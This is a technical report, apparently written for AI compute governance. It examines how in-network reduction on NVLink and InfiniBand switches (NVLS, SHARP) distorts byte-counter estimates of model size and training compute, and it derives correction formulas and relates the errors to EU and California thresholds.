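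SCIN is a research design with a small prototype built from programmable chips, with four endpoints and one switch. On the prototype, a 16 MB all-reduce ran at 92.4% of the link's speed in each direction, so no endpoint can have sent more than 1.08M, compared with 1.5M for a ring of four. In simulations of eight GPUs, the 8-bit version was up to 2.6 times as fast as NVLS for large arrays, and the time to a model's first output token fell by a factor of up to 1.42. The additions to the switch would occupy about 4 square millimetres even in an old manufacturing process, less than 2% of the area of the H100-generation NVSwitch, so cost is unlikely to stop a manufacturer from adopting something similar.

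A switch of this kind would also hold the payload size, group size and number format, which a count of link bytes does not include and an inspector currently has to infer. Each instruction to SCIN's processor contains them as the length of the transfer, a list of the accelerators that supply data and receive the result, and a marker for 8-bit data.

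## What counters record when a switch does the adding

With NVLS and SHARP, no single record holds the payload, the group size and the number format. An inspector has to piece them together from counters on the GPU, the network card and the switch, and from the records of the programs that manage the network. The byte counts are accurate, but an all-reduce of 256 MB and one of 448 MB can produce the same reading at every port in the network if the GPUs do the adding in one and the switches do it in the other. Nvidia's switches also have counters for reductions, which can distinguish the two cases, but the public documentation barely explains them.

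### NVLink counters on the GPU

In the NVLS all-reduce of a 256 MB array on eight GPUs, each GPU sends and receives 288 MB of data. Nvidia's command-line tool can report NVLink traffic as data alone or, where the hardware supports it, as data plus protocol overhead, according to the help text reproduced in *Got a message "Failed to get throughput counters"*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum.

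The count of data alone should rise by 288 MB in each direction. The count with overhead depends on how the GPU packs the data. With full 128-byte packets, the 16-byte headers, requests and acknowledgements that Jiang and colleagues assume, and one acknowledgement per broadcast write, GPU A's link carries:

| Traffic, including headers | A sends | A receives |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for sums | 4 MB | 32 MB |
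| Values sent for adding, and finished sums | 288 MB | 36 MB |
| Broadcast of finished segments | 36 MB | 288 MB |
| Acknowledgements | 32 MB | 4 MB |
| Total | 360 MB | 360 MB |

Overhead adds 25% here and would add the same percentage to a ring, raising its count from 448 MB to 560 MB, so the two methods can still be told apart. Errors arise when someone confuses a count that includes overhead with a count of data alone. An inspector who read 360 MB as pure data and divided it by the NVLS factor of 1.125 would get a payload of 320 MB instead of 256 MB.

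The labels don't always prevent this mistake. In the forum thread, a participant asks for only data on an A100 server, and the program labels every figure "Raw". The first GPU's 12 links each show about 49.6 million KiB sent and almost the same amount received, or 609 GB each way for the whole GPU. The output doesn't identify the job that moved those bytes, the operations it used or the number of GPUs involved.

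DCGM, NVIDIA's monitoring program for data centres, has more fields, but none listed in NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* identifies the collective operation, gives the group size or marks traffic that a switch reduced. Some fields count the NVLink bytes, including headers, that each GPU and each of its links sends and receives. Another pair gives total bytes on NVLink 5 and later, which covers the B200 but not the H100. NVIDIA's *Topology and NVLink* advises users to subtract a baseline counter reading from a later one.

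The counts also combine traffic caused by programs on different GPUs. Of the 256 MB that A sends for adding, 224 MB is in response to requests from the other seven GPUs, but A's counter records all of it as data sent by A. If GPU B alone read the sum of the whole array, A would send 256 MB even though its own program requested nothing.

Nvidia's profiling tools for the H100 also separate requests from responses in each direction, which hints at the all-reduce method used. A write carries its data in the request, while a read returns its data in the response. In the NVLS all-reduce, A would therefore send 32 MB in requests and 256 MB in responses. In a ring where each GPU writes to its neighbour's memory, all 448 MB would go out in requests. A large amount of response data suggests that other GPUs were reading A's memory, but ordinary reads by a single GPU also produce it.

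### Port counters on the network card

DCGM doesn't cover traffic between servers well. Its fields for Nvidia's ConnectX network cards give the card's health, errors, temperature and PCIe connection, but no byte counts. An inspector would have to use the InfiniBand port counters instead, which an operator can collect with Nvidia's network management software, UFM.

Suppose eight servers, each with one network card, perform a SHARP all-reduce of 256 MB. As in the earlier reduction-tree example, four servers connect to each of two leaf switches, and both leaf switches connect to one upper switch. In streaming mode, each card's port should record 256 MB sent and 256 MB received, plus a few percent for headers. With a ring all-reduce, each port would record 448 MB each way.

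The InfiniBand counter includes headers because it covers everything between the marker that starts a packet and the checksum that ends it. NVIDIA's *Supported Port Counters and Events* defines transmitted data as the number of bytes divided by four, so the all-reduce would add about 64 million to the raw counter. The table in NVIDIA's *low frequency secondary telemetry fields*, however, describes the corresponding fields in bytes. Reading the raw counter as bytes would understate the traffic by a factor of four, a larger error than mistaking SHARP for a ring.

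The same table has separate counts of unicast packets, which have one destination, and multicast packets. These counts can't rule out SHARP, because its streaming mode returns totals over reliable connections, so large reductions use unicast packets just as a ring does. Multicast packets would appear if the job used SHARP's low-latency mode or a multicast-based all-gather.

UFM also records the device at the other end of each cable. For a server's card, that device is the leaf switch, whether the switch adds the data or forwards it to another server.

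By default, UFM collects this set of fields every 300 seconds. At the 190 Gb/s that Graham and colleagues measured, a 256 MB all-reduce takes about 11 milliseconds, so one reading could combine more than 27,000 of them. The same reading also covers any idle time, other operations and other jobs on the card.

### Byte counts at the switch's ports

Switches also count bytes at each port. For NVLink switches, NVIDIA's *NVLink Interface Commands* shows bytes and packets in and out of a port. The count at a port connected to an accelerator or a network card matches the endpoint's count with the directions swapped, so it only provides a second measurement of the same link. Counts at ports between switches add new information because no endpoint meter covers those links.

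In the example with eight servers, each leaf switch takes in 1,024 MB from its four servers and sends 256 MB to the upper switch. A ring with neighbours grouped by leaf switch has the same 4:1 ratio, so the ratio alone is not clear evidence of reduction in the switch.

| Port | Ring, 256 MB array | SHARP, 256 MB array | SHARP, 448 MB array |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf switch to each server | 448 MB | 256 MB | 448 MB |
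| Leaf switch to upper switch | 448 MB | 256 MB | 448 MB |

All figures are per direction. A ring all-reduce of 256 MB and a SHARP all-reduce of 448 MB give the same reading at every port, apart from small differences in headers and acknowledgements. Adding more port counters would therefore not show whether the servers were training a model of 128 million or 224 million parameters.

In a ring where every neighbour is on the other leaf switch, each leaf switch sends 1,792 MB upward, four times as much as any one server sends. Counts that high show that the leaf switches weren't merging the arrays. Low counts between switches, however, are consistent with both SHARP and a well-ordered ring.

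Byte counts on NVSwitch systems have the same ambiguity. An NVLS all-reduce of 256 MB on eight GPUs puts 288 MB through each GPU's ports in each direction, and so does a ring all-reduce of about 165 MB.

### Bytes into and out of a switch

Comparing the total bytes entering and leaving a switch across all its ports gives a different kind of evidence. An ordinary switch forwards each packet once, so nearly as many bytes leave it as enter. A switch that adds arrays together takes in several and sends out one, while a switch that copies data sends out more bytes than it takes in.

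In an offloaded reduce-scatter, each of N accelerators sends M bytes and receives M/N. The switch therefore takes in N × M bytes and sends out N × M/N, which is M, a ratio of N to 1. In an offloaded all-gather, each accelerator sends M/N and receives M, so the ratio is 1 to N. For eight GPUs and a 256 MB array, the totals are:

| Operation | Into the switch | Out of the switch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
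| Ring reduce-scatter or all-gather | 1,792 MB | 1,792 MB | 1 to 1 |
| NVLS reduce-scatter | 2,048 MB | 256 MB | 8 to 1 |
| NVLS all-gather | 256 MB | 2,048 MB | 1 to 8 |
| NVLS all-reduce | 2,304 MB | 2,304 MB | 1 to 1 |

If the accelerators keep their own shares local, the ratios are 7 to 1 and 1 to 7.

An all-reduce's sent and received byte counts balance because the imbalances in its two halves, adding and broadcasting, cancel. Frequent counter readings might not reveal the separate halves, because NCCL overlaps them. A B200's links carry 900 GB/s each way, and each half takes at least as long as moving M bytes in one direction, so running one half after the other would limit the payload rate to 450 GB/s. The tests in *Demystifying NVSHMEM* reached 479 GB/s, so NCCL must have been broadcasting finished parts of the array while it was still adding others.

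A sharded training step shows an imbalance between bytes entering and leaving the switch only with some settings. For the 8-billion-parameter model on eight accelerators, a step with two all-gathers and one reduce-scatter, all with 16-bit values, sends 160 GB into the switch and 272 GB out. If the program adds gradients as 32-bit numbers, 288 GB goes in each direction, and the totals for the whole step would look like those from a switch that only forwards packets. If the accelerators also keep the gathered parameters for the backward pass, the step has only one all-gather, and 272 GB goes in and 160 GB comes out.

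Equal incoming and outgoing totals are therefore not evidence against offload. If the switch isn't dropping packets, a higher incoming total is strong evidence for offload, because the extra bytes never left the switch. The difference is a lower bound on the bytes the switch absorbed by adding, since any copying during the same period would have increased the outgoing total.

In a tree of InfiniBand switches, the ratio of bytes received to bytes sent at a switch depends on its place in the tree. This example uses a SHARP reduce-scatter on the eight servers and assumes that the upper switch returns to each leaf switch only the segments its servers need. Each leaf switch receives 4M from its servers and 0.5M from above. It sends M upward and 0.5M down, so its ratio is 3 to 1. The upper switch receives 2M and sends M, a ratio of 2 to 1. To find the full ratio of 8 to 1, an inspector would have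 to add up the counts from both leaf switches, using only the ports that connect to servers.

### NVSwitch's reduction counters

NVIDIA's *NVLink Info*, a page in UFM's telemetry documentation, lists fields called reduction counters but does not define them or give their units. The fields' likely meanings follow from the messages that Jiang and colleagues trace through an NVLS all-reduce.

For the 256 MB all-reduce on eight GPUs, the fields should then show the following totals. The field meanings and the totals are both inferred, and the totals again assume full 128-byte packets.

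| Field (multicast traffic) | Probable meaning | Packets | Array data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming read requests | Requests for sums | 2 million | none |
| Incoming read responses | Values that the GPUs supply | 16 million | 2,048 MB |
| Generated read responses | Sums that the switch returns | 2 million | 256 MB |
| Incoming write requests | Finished segments to broadcast | 2 million | 256 MB |
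| Incoming write responses | Acknowledgements from the GPUs | 16 million | none |
| Generated write responses | Combined acknowledgements | 2 million | none |

If this interpretation is right, these counters provide the information that byte counts lack. The generated read responses total 256 MB, the size of the payload. Dividing the incoming read responses by the generated ones gives 8, the group size. A ring would leave every field in the table at zero. If the switch only copied data, as it does in an all-gather or in NVIDIA's MultiShot method, only the write fields would rise.

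The ratio is more reliable than the absolute figures. Nvidia lists a "data" field even for read requests, which carry no array data, so these fields may count headers or something else. Dividing one packet count by the other gives the group size without relying on the data fields.

Even with exact definitions, different operations could give the same totals. A reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather of the same size gives the same totals as an all-reduce. In the one-shot method, all eight GPUs read the sum of the whole 256 MB array, so the switch would generate 2,048 MB of sums and broadcast nothing. These totals would match those of a reduce-scatter on an array eight times as large.

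Another field, "mlid", probably stands for multicast local identifier, InfiniBand's term for the address of a multicast group. If the switch keeps a separate count for each identifier, an inspector could tell apart two jobs on the same switch. A related register lists these identifiers by port, so it may show which ports belong to each group.

A setting called "exclude_include_self" seems to determine whether the GPU that makes a request also contributes its own data through the switch. If it doesn't, the switch would receive seven responses for every sum it returned in a group of eight GPUs. A ratio of seven could therefore mean seven GPUs with their own data included or eight with it excluded, so an inspector would have to read this setting along with the counters to calculate the group size.

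The layout of the switches also affects how an inspector should total their readings. GPUs in a DGX H100 server spread their traffic over four switch chips. If the spread is even, each chip generates only 64 MB of the 256 MB of sums, and an inspector would have to add the readings from all four. Nvidia also lists fields for "up" and "down" ports, which suggests that the telemetry allows for more than one layer of switches. In such a network, upper switches would add partial sums from lower ones, so adding the readings of both layers would count the same data twice.

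None of the reduction counters records the number format, so a payload of 256 MB could be 128 million 16-bit values or 64 million 32-bit ones. The telemetry has separate fields for rounding, but these appear to describe how a switch is configured and have no entry for individual operations. They also change between versions. The earlier page, NVIDIA's *NVLink Info*, names individual formats such as bfloat16, while the later one has "native" and "mixed" settings for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers.

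Public documentation is even thinner for NMX-T, the telemetry in Nvidia's management software for NVLink switches. NVIDIA's *Counters* (2025) is a single sentence that refers readers to a numbered document on NVOnline, the company's partner portal.

### SHARP's packet counters

InfiniBand switches count reductions at the aggregation nodes, the units that do the adding. Nvidia's diagnostic program treats these nodes as separate devices. The sample output in Nvidia's *Aggregation Trees Diagnostics* lists four switches and, on another line, four aggregation nodes.

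The same program can print the aggregation nodes' traffic counters. In NVIDIA's published example, these cover packets sent, acknowledgements, retries, timeouts and discarded packets. None is in bytes, and every value is zero. A separate option prints per-port counters for streaming reductions, but the page shows no sample output for it.

If the count of packets sent includes streaming traffic, one 256 MB all-reduce on the eight servers would clearly raise it. InfiniBand packets carry at most 4,096 bytes of data, so one copy of the array takes at least 62,500 packets. Each leaf switch's aggregation node sends one copy up and four copies down, or at least 312,500 packets, and the upper node sends two copies, or at least 125,000. A ring would add nothing to these counters because its packets go from server to server and never to an aggregation node.

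The counters could therefore distinguish the two jobs that produce the same byte count at every port. They measure the payload less exactly, since the number of packets depends on packet size. An inspector could compare the packet counts with the byte counts at neighbouring ports, provided no other job used those ports at the same time.

### Records of group membership

The network's management software instead records which switches and network cards each reduction job uses. SHARP's Aggregation Manager needs a list of the participating network cards to set up a reduction tree. NVIDIA's guide to the UFM programming interface shows the resulting record for each active job, which contains a job number, the type of each tree, the switches at each level and the identifiers of the network cards below them. For the example job, the record should list eight cards, four under each leaf switch.

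No byte counter contains this list. The job record has no byte or operation counts, and it doesn't show whether a given all-reduce used the tree, since NCCL makes that choice for each operation. Suppose a card has sent 256 MB and the manager's record gives a group of eight. The payload was 256 MB if the switches did the adding or 146 MB if the servers used a ring, and the aggregation nodes' packet counters could indicate which.

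The number of cards in a record can also differ from the group size of a reduction. In the arrangement of 16 servers with eight GPUs and eight cards each, every reduction between servers combines data from 16 cards. If the software registered all the cards as one job, the record would list 128 cards.

NVIDIA's *sharp_am Telemetry* also describes summary statistics that the manager publishes. They include the number of active jobs, how many of these requested streaming, how many levels their trees have and how long completed jobs lasted. A histogram groups active jobs by number of network cards, but its last category is 1,025 or more, so it counts a job with 1,100 cards and one with 50,000 in the same category. The individual records are far more useful than the statistics for the jobs of most interest to a regulator.

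Similar records exist for NVLS. NVIDIA's *Multicast Object Management* explains that software creates a multicast object for a "team of devices", adds each GPU to it and attaches memory on each one. A request then goes to Fabric Manager, the program that configures the NVLink switches. In NVIDIA's published GPU driver source code, this request contains the number of GPUs in the team, a handle for each GPU and the amount of memory to set aside.

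This gives the size of the team but not its activity. The amount of memory is the size of a buffer that the GPUs can reuse for any number of arrays, and the request has no field for the operations that follow. The published messages also don't show how a team's handle relates to the "mlid" in the reduction counters, so an inspector could list the teams and read the counters but might not be able to match them.

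| Record | Bytes | Group membership | Whether a switch did the adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and network-card counters | Yes | No | No |
| Byte counts at switch ports | Yes | No | Only if more bytes enter than leave |
| NVSwitch reduction counters | Probably | Probably, by port | Probably |
| Aggregation nodes' packet counters | No, only packets | No | Probably |
| SHARP job records | No | Yes, by network card | Only that a job could use it |
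| Fabric Manager's team requests | No | Yes, by GPU | Only that a team could use it |

### Tools for operators

NVIDIA built these counters and records for people who run networks. It says UFM's telemetry is for monitoring "network performance and conditions", and the guidance on NVLink counters explains how to find the cause of a slow or faulty connection. An operator has no reason to falsify readings used for that purpose, and the counters are not protected against an operator who does.

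Several records are easy to erase or switch off. One option of the InfiniBand diagnostic program clears the SHARP counters. The Aggregation Manager's history starts over whenever the manager restarts or a backup takes over, and its telemetry is off unless the operator enables it in a configuration file. NVIDIA's *NvLink Methods* lists the functions for freezing and resetting the GPU's traffic counters as no longer supported, which makes those counters slightly harder to tamper with than before. Users can still reset the NVLink error counters.

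Even without a reset function, the figures reach an inspector through drivers and management programs that the operator installs and controls. The driver's source code includes a warning about this kind of data, in a comment that debugging-only fields in the messages to Fabric Manager, including the GPU's unique identifier, "shouldn't be trusted".

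## Correcting a count for offloaded reduction

An inspector with a trustworthy count of link bytes still has to convert it into a quantity that a rule refers to, such as model size or training computation. The conversion factor depends on whether a switch performed the reduction. In the example below, an inspector who wrongly assumes ring reduction would underestimate the size of an 8-billion-parameter model by 36% from one counter and by 50% from another. Four methods can limit or remove this error, and they differ mostly in how much the inspector has to learn from the operator.

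### Payload or ring-equivalent bytes

A correction can estimate either the payload M or the ring-equivalent bytes, which are the link bytes the same operation would have produced with a ring and no offload. Engineers already use a similar measure. Nvidia's NCCL tests calculate bus bandwidth with the ring's factor, whether or not the switch did the reduction. A regulator might like ring-equivalent bytes because they would keep new readings comparable with those from older hardware, which had no reduction in NVSwitch.

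The weakness of a ring-equivalent count is that it changes with the size and arrangement of the group. For the same model, reducing a 16 GB gradient takes 16 GB of ring traffic per accelerator with two accelerators, 28 GB with eight and almost 32 GB with 1,024. The split between links also varies. If 1,024 GPUs in servers of eight formed one big ring, seven GPUs in each server would send everything over NVLink and the eighth would send everything through its network card. If they reduced within servers first, every GPU would use both links. A rule about ring-equivalent bytes on the network card would therefore need to specify how the ring is arranged.

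Payload has neither problem, which is why Avesani and colleagues keep it separate from network traffic. For gradients, it is the number of parameters times the bytes per value. It is also closer to what regulators want to know. *Training compute* (Sayssa, 2025) quotes the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models, according to which training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. If an inspector knows the number of tokens from another source, a payload estimate that is 36% too low therefore makes the compute estimate 36% too low as well. If the inspector has to guess the tokens from the size of the model, at a fixed number per parameter, the error enters twice, so an estimate of half the true size gives a quarter of the true compute.

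Payload depends on the training method. Plain data-parallel training of an 8-billion-parameter model reduces 16 GB per step, while full sharding moves the same 16 GB through three operations, for a total payload of 48 GB. The inspector needs to know which operations a step contains, even if the count uses ring-equivalent bytes.

### An example with 1,024 GPUs

Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 128 servers with eight GPUs each, using two-byte gradients, so M is 16 GB. The job follows Liu and colleagues' three steps: a reduce-scatter inside each server, an all-reduce of each GPU's 2 GB segment across the 128 servers, and an all-gather inside each server. The group size is 8 and the payload is 16 GB over NVLink, while at the network card the group size is 128 and the payload is 2 GB.

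| What does the adding | Each GPU sends over NVLink | Each network card sends |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs only | 28 GB | 3.97 GB |
| NVSwitch inside servers, GPUs between them | 18 GB | 3.97 GB |
| NVSwitch inside servers, InfiniBand switches between them | 18 GB | 2 GB |

An inspector who sees only the last row and assumes rings would divide the NVLink reading by 1.75 and get 10.3 GB, or 5.1 billion parameters. The card reading would give a segment of 1.01 GB, or 8.1 GB across the eight GPUs, which corresponds to 4.0 billion parameters. The disagreement might make the inspector suspicious, but both estimates are far too low.

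The card's count, unlike NVLink's, can be converted to the right total without knowing whether the developer used tensor parallelism inside each server. If the developer had used it, each GPU would hold one eighth of the model and would all-reduce the 2 GB gradient of that part with its counterparts in other servers, so the card would show the same count as before. NVLink would carry the sums that tensor parallelism needs within each layer, which have a different size and no fixed relation to the number of parameters. Multiplying the card's payload by eight gives the right total in both arrangements, so an inspector who knows little about the job should start with the card's count, even though its possible error from offload is larger.

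### A range that requires no knowledge of the switches

If an inspector knows only the group size N and the bytes sent R, and knows that the traffic comes from all-reduces, the count still limits the payload. For groups of at least three, a ring sends the most bytes per byte of payload and an all-reduce with NVLS the fewest, so

R × N/(2(N − 1)) ≤ M ≤ R × N/(N + 1).

The two ends are equal with three GPUs and reversed with two. The upper end comes from the factor 1 + 1/N that Jiang and colleagues give for NVLS. That factor doesn't apply to SHARP, where an endpoint sends exactly M, so the upper end on the network card is R.

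For the three rows above, the ranges in billions of parameters are:

| What does the adding | From NVLink | From the network card | Consistent with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs only | 8.0 to 12.4 | 8.0 to 15.9 | 8.0 to 12.4 |
| NVSwitch and GPUs | 5.1 to 8.0 | 8.0 to 15.9 | 8.0 |
| NVSwitch and InfiniBand switches | 5.1 to 8.0 | 4.0 to 8.0 | 5.1 to 8.0 |

In the middle row, the two endpoint counters together are enough to answer the question. The ratio of NVLink bytes to card bytes is 7.1 with no offload, 4.5 with NVLS alone, 14 with SHARP alone and 9 with both. If a job consists only of this all-reduce and offloads each stage completely or not at all, the inspector could therefore tell from this ratio which case applies, without any data from a switch.

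Real jobs will often break those conditions. For example, tensor-parallel sums would add to the NVLink count. Partial offload can also produce readings that match another case. If NVSwitch did all the adding inside servers and the InfiniBand switches did 72% of the adding between servers, the readings would be 18 GB and 2.55 GB, a ratio of 7.1. Those readings would fit a model of 5.1 billion parameters with no offload just as well.

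An inspector who needs a single figure can choose the point inside the range that keeps the largest possible percentage error as small as possible. For NVLink, this is

M ≈ 2RN/(3N − 1), with an error of at most (N − 3)/(3N − 1).

For eight GPUs, the error is at most 22%. The reading of 18 GB gives 6.3 billion parameters and the reading of 28 GB gives 9.7 billion, although the true count is 8 billion in both cases. The maximum error grows with the size of the group, to 32% for the 72 GPUs of a rack-sized NVLink system and 33% for the 128 endpoints on the InfiniBand side, but it never exceeds one third.

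This is close to the 30% margin of error that the EU's guidelines accept for estimates of training compute, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. The NVLink formula stays within that margin for groups of up to 27 GPUs, but leaves little room for other errors, such as a wrong number of tokens. The margin is also meant for developers who estimate their own compute with full access to their records. The ring assumption gives estimates that are 36% and 50% too low, which are both outside the margin.

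The range covers rings and the standard NVLS method, but other methods can fall outside it. With NVIDIA's MultiShot, in which GPUs add and the switch only copies, each of eight GPUs sends exactly 16 GB, for which the formula's upper end would be 14.2 GB. A cautious inspector would therefore use R as the upper limit everywhere, because every accelerator in an uncompressed all-reduce has to send at least M. There is no equally safe lower limit, because software can always send more than it needs to, as the one-shot NVLS method does, and an operator can do the same to confuse an inspector.

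A count of 18 GB sent per step proves that the gradient was no larger than 18 GB, or 9 billion parameters at two bytes each. A developer could therefore use the count to show that a model is below a size limit, without disclosing anything about the switches. The count is much weaker evidence for a regulator trying to show that a model is above the limit, because padding could have raised it.

### A known share of offloaded operations

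The range shrinks to a single value if the inspector knows what fraction f of the payload went through switches that did the adding. With a for the ring's factor and b for the offloaded one,

M = R/(f × b + (1 − f) × a).

For the network cards in the example, a is 1.98 and b is 1. Suppose another job occupies the switches' reduction tree during a quarter of the training steps, so f is 0.75. Each card then sends an average of 2.49 GB per step, and the formula gives a 2 GB segment and 8 billion parameters. An inspector who assumed rings throughout would get 5.0 billion. One who knew that the operator "uses SHARP" and assumed it was used throughout would get 10 billion, which is 25% too high, whereas the usual error is an underestimate.

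A rough value of f is still useful, because an error of 0.1 in f changes an estimate based on the card's byte count by at most 10%. Knowing f to within 0.3 is therefore enough to stay inside a 30% margin. The fraction has to refer to payload, though. If half of the payload is offloaded, that half accounts for only about a third of the card's link bytes, and taking f to mean half of the link bytes would overestimate the model's size by 12%.

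Settings alone aren't enough to determine f, because NCCL chooses a method for each operation. Defaults also vary. Nebius, a cloud company, says in its documentation that NVLS is typically on by default but some container images may disable it.

Logs of individual operations are better evidence. If a log lists each all-reduce with its size and method, the inspector can get the payload by adding up the sizes and doesn't need f. The inspector can then use the byte count to check the log. If the log lists a 2 GB all-reduce per step across 128 servers using SHARP, each card should have sent slightly more than 2 GB per step. If the counter shows 3.97 GB, either the log has the wrong method or size, or the card also carried other traffic.

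The correction relies on the operator to report f accurately. An operator who wants a model to look small has a reason to claim that the job used rings, and byte counts on the network card cannot disprove this. A developer could train the 8-billion-parameter model with SHARP but declare 4 billion parameters and no offload, and the 2 GB reading would match that declaration.

### The ratio of sent to received bytes

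In an all-reduce, sent and received bytes are equal with or without offload, so their ratio is no help in plain data-parallel training. In sharded training it can be. Let S be the total payload of the reduce-scatters in a step and G the total payload of the all-gathers. If switches handle all of them, each accelerator sends S + G/N and receives S/N + G. Those are two equations with two unknowns, and their solution is

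S = N × (N × sent − received)/(N² − 1)

G = N × (N × received − sent)/(N² − 1).

With full sharding of the example model, each GPU would send 20 GB and receive 34 GB over NVLink. From these counts, the formulas correctly return 16 GB for the reduce-scatter and 32 GB for the two all-gathers. The inspector hardly needs the formulas on the network card, where the group is larger, because each card would send 2.03 GB and receive 4.02 GB, almost exactly the 2 GB it reduces and the 4 GB it gathers. With rings, the card would show 5.95 GB in each direction, and the inspector could recover only the sum of S and G.

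If the inspector knows that a step has two all-gathers for every reduce-scatter and that all values take two bytes, they can also estimate f from the ratio of sent to received bytes. Over NVLink, this ratio is 0.59 with full offload and 1 with rings. If a GPU sent 31 GB and received 38 GB, the ratio would be 0.82, which would mean that the switch handled half of each operation.

An imbalance between bytes sent and received is good evidence of offload across a whole group of accelerators or at a switch's ports. It is weaker evidence at a single accelerator, which can send more than it receives for other reasons, such as its place in a pipeline.

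Equal send and receive counts do not rule out offloaded reduction. Suppose the switch handles every reduce-scatter but only one of the two all-gathers, perhaps because the program uses a different method in the backward pass. Each GPU then sends 32 GB and receives 32 GB, so an inspector would think the traffic came from a ring and infer 6.1 billion parameters. With full offload, gathering 16-bit parameters but reducing 32-bit gradients also balances the two directions, and assuming a ring again gives 5.1 billion.

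Adding the two directions removes some of this sensitivity. With full offload, sent plus received bytes equal (1 + 1/N) × (S + G), however the payload is divided between the two kinds of operation. An inspector who is confident that offload was full, but unsure how often the program gathers its parameters, can recover the total payload from the sum. To work out the number of parameters, the inspector would still need to know the number of operations per step.

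If each accelerator's own share stays local, the NVLink readings are 18 GB and 30 GB, and the formulas above give a total payload about 11% too low.

### Using the switch's reduction counters

NVSwitch's reduction counters could make most of this arithmetic unnecessary. The fields NVIDIA lists probably report the payload (16 GB per step in each server of the example) and the group size directly. If so, an inspector wouldn't need to know N in advance or choose between conversion factors.

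The inspector would first need field definitions, readings from every switch chip that shares the work, and confirmation that the job used the standard NVLS method, since the one-shot method would multiply the count by eight.

On InfiniBand, SHARP's packet counters give only an upper limit on the payload. That limit is the packet count for one copy of the array multiplied by 4,096 bytes.

Reduction counters are also blind to anything the accelerators add themselves, so for a mixed job the inspector needs endpoint counts as well. If Q is the payload that the switch counted and R the bytes that each accelerator sent, then

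M = Q + (R − b × Q)/a.

The term b × Q is the number of link bytes from offloaded operations, and dividing the remaining link bytes by the ring's factor converts them to payload. If NVSwitch handled half of the example's gradient, each GPU would send 23 GB and Q would be 8 GB. Offloaded operations would account for 9 GB of the bytes sent. Dividing the other 14 GB by 1.75 gives another 8 GB of payload, for a total payload of 16 GB.

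The same formula can also reveal errors in the data. If b × Q is larger than R, the switch has apparently summed more than the accelerators sent, so either one of the records is wrong or the inspector has misread a field. This is the only one of the four methods that can correct the count for a partly offloaded all-reduce without the operator's account of f.

### Counting the same data twice

The subtraction in that formula is necessary because the offloaded half appears in both the endpoint and switch readings. Every value that the switch added first crossed an accelerator's link. An inspector who adds the two readings, reasoning that offload moved some of the work from the accelerators to the switch, counts that half twice. In the half-offloaded case, converting all 23 GB with the ring's factor and then adding the switch's 8 GB gives 21.1 GB, or 10.6 billion parameters.

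Port counters can cause a simpler kind of double counting. The 18 GB that a GPU sends over NVLink are the same bytes as the 18 GB that arrive at the switch's ports. Adding the two counts and dividing by the NVLS factor doubles the estimated model size to 16 billion parameters.

Double counting is hard to notice when it partly cancels the ring error. An inspector who adds the byte counts from both ends of the network card's link and assumes rings gets 8.1 billion parameters for the job with SHARP, which is almost exactly right. Doubling would then look like a sound correction for offload, but the same method gives 16 billion for that job with SHARP turned off, about twice the correct number.

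A cluster-wide total should include the payloads of all eight cards in a server, because each card handles a different segment. It should include only one server, because all 128 servers handle copies of the same segments. Adding the reduction counts of all 128 would turn a 16 GB gradient into 2,048 GB. The payloads on NVLink and on the cards also describe the same gradient at successive stages of a single all-reduce, so adding them would count it twice.

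Proposals to meter arithmetic face a similar problem. Ansari describes a design in which a separate "guarantee processor" monitors every instruction and data transfer of an AI chip, partly so that it can count operations without counting any twice. For link bytes, a convention of using the bytes sent at the endpoints as the basic record, and switch readings only to choose or check the conversion factor, would prevent most mistakes.

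### How much a factor of two matters

A factor of two matters very little when comparing the largest models with the thresholds now in law. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations of training compute. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶, according to the National Law Review. David Sacks, the former Trump administration adviser, put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ in remarks reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Half of that is still 50 times the EU's threshold and five times California's.

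The error is also small compared with the growth of training runs. Ansari gives a doubling time of about six months for frontier training compute, and Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) reports about five months, citing Stanford's AI Index. A factor of two therefore equals five or six months of growth, and the factor of 1.56 for NVLS in a group of eight equals three or four. The supply of chips grows more slowly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If training runs slowed to that pace, a factor of two would equal nine months of growth.

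Lawmakers' choices of threshold vary by more than offload could distort any reading. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶. California reviews its definitions once a year. O'Gara and colleagues report that the largest runs grow more than fourfold annually, so between reviews these runs outgrow a fixed threshold by more than that distortion.

But a threshold applies to particular models, and some of them will be close to it. An inspector who assumes a ring will miss any run whose true compute exceeds the threshold by less than the error. If runs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the inspector would miss about 30% of those between one and ten times the threshold when using the network card, and 19% when using NVLink within servers of eight.

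With the example model, this could happen at the EU's lower threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ operations as the level above which a model that generates language, images or video may count as general-purpose. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²³ operations. An inspector who assumed rings would calculate 0.93 × 10²³ from NVLink or 0.73 × 10²³ from the card, and would wrongly place the model below the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, the true figure would be 7.2 × 10²³, and the inspector would still place the model above the threshold despite the mistake. The eight reference models behind the threshold are of similar scale, ranging from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ operations, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

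Rules that compare two runs can be more sensitive to this error than rules with a fixed threshold. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model may become its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If an inspector estimated both amounts from network counts and both runs used SHARP to the same extent, the error would cancel. If only the modification used SHARP, the inspector's estimate would be about half the true share, and modifications that took up to two thirds of the original training compute would appear to be below the limit.

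Offload would most directly affect a cap on traffic itself, such as the bandwidth limits that O'Gara and colleagues suggest. If the cap were 28 GB per step over NVLink and assumed ring reduction, an operator could turn on NVLS and train a model with 12.4 billion parameters within it instead of 8 billion. Under a similar cap on network card traffic, turning on SHARP would allow a model nearly twice as large.

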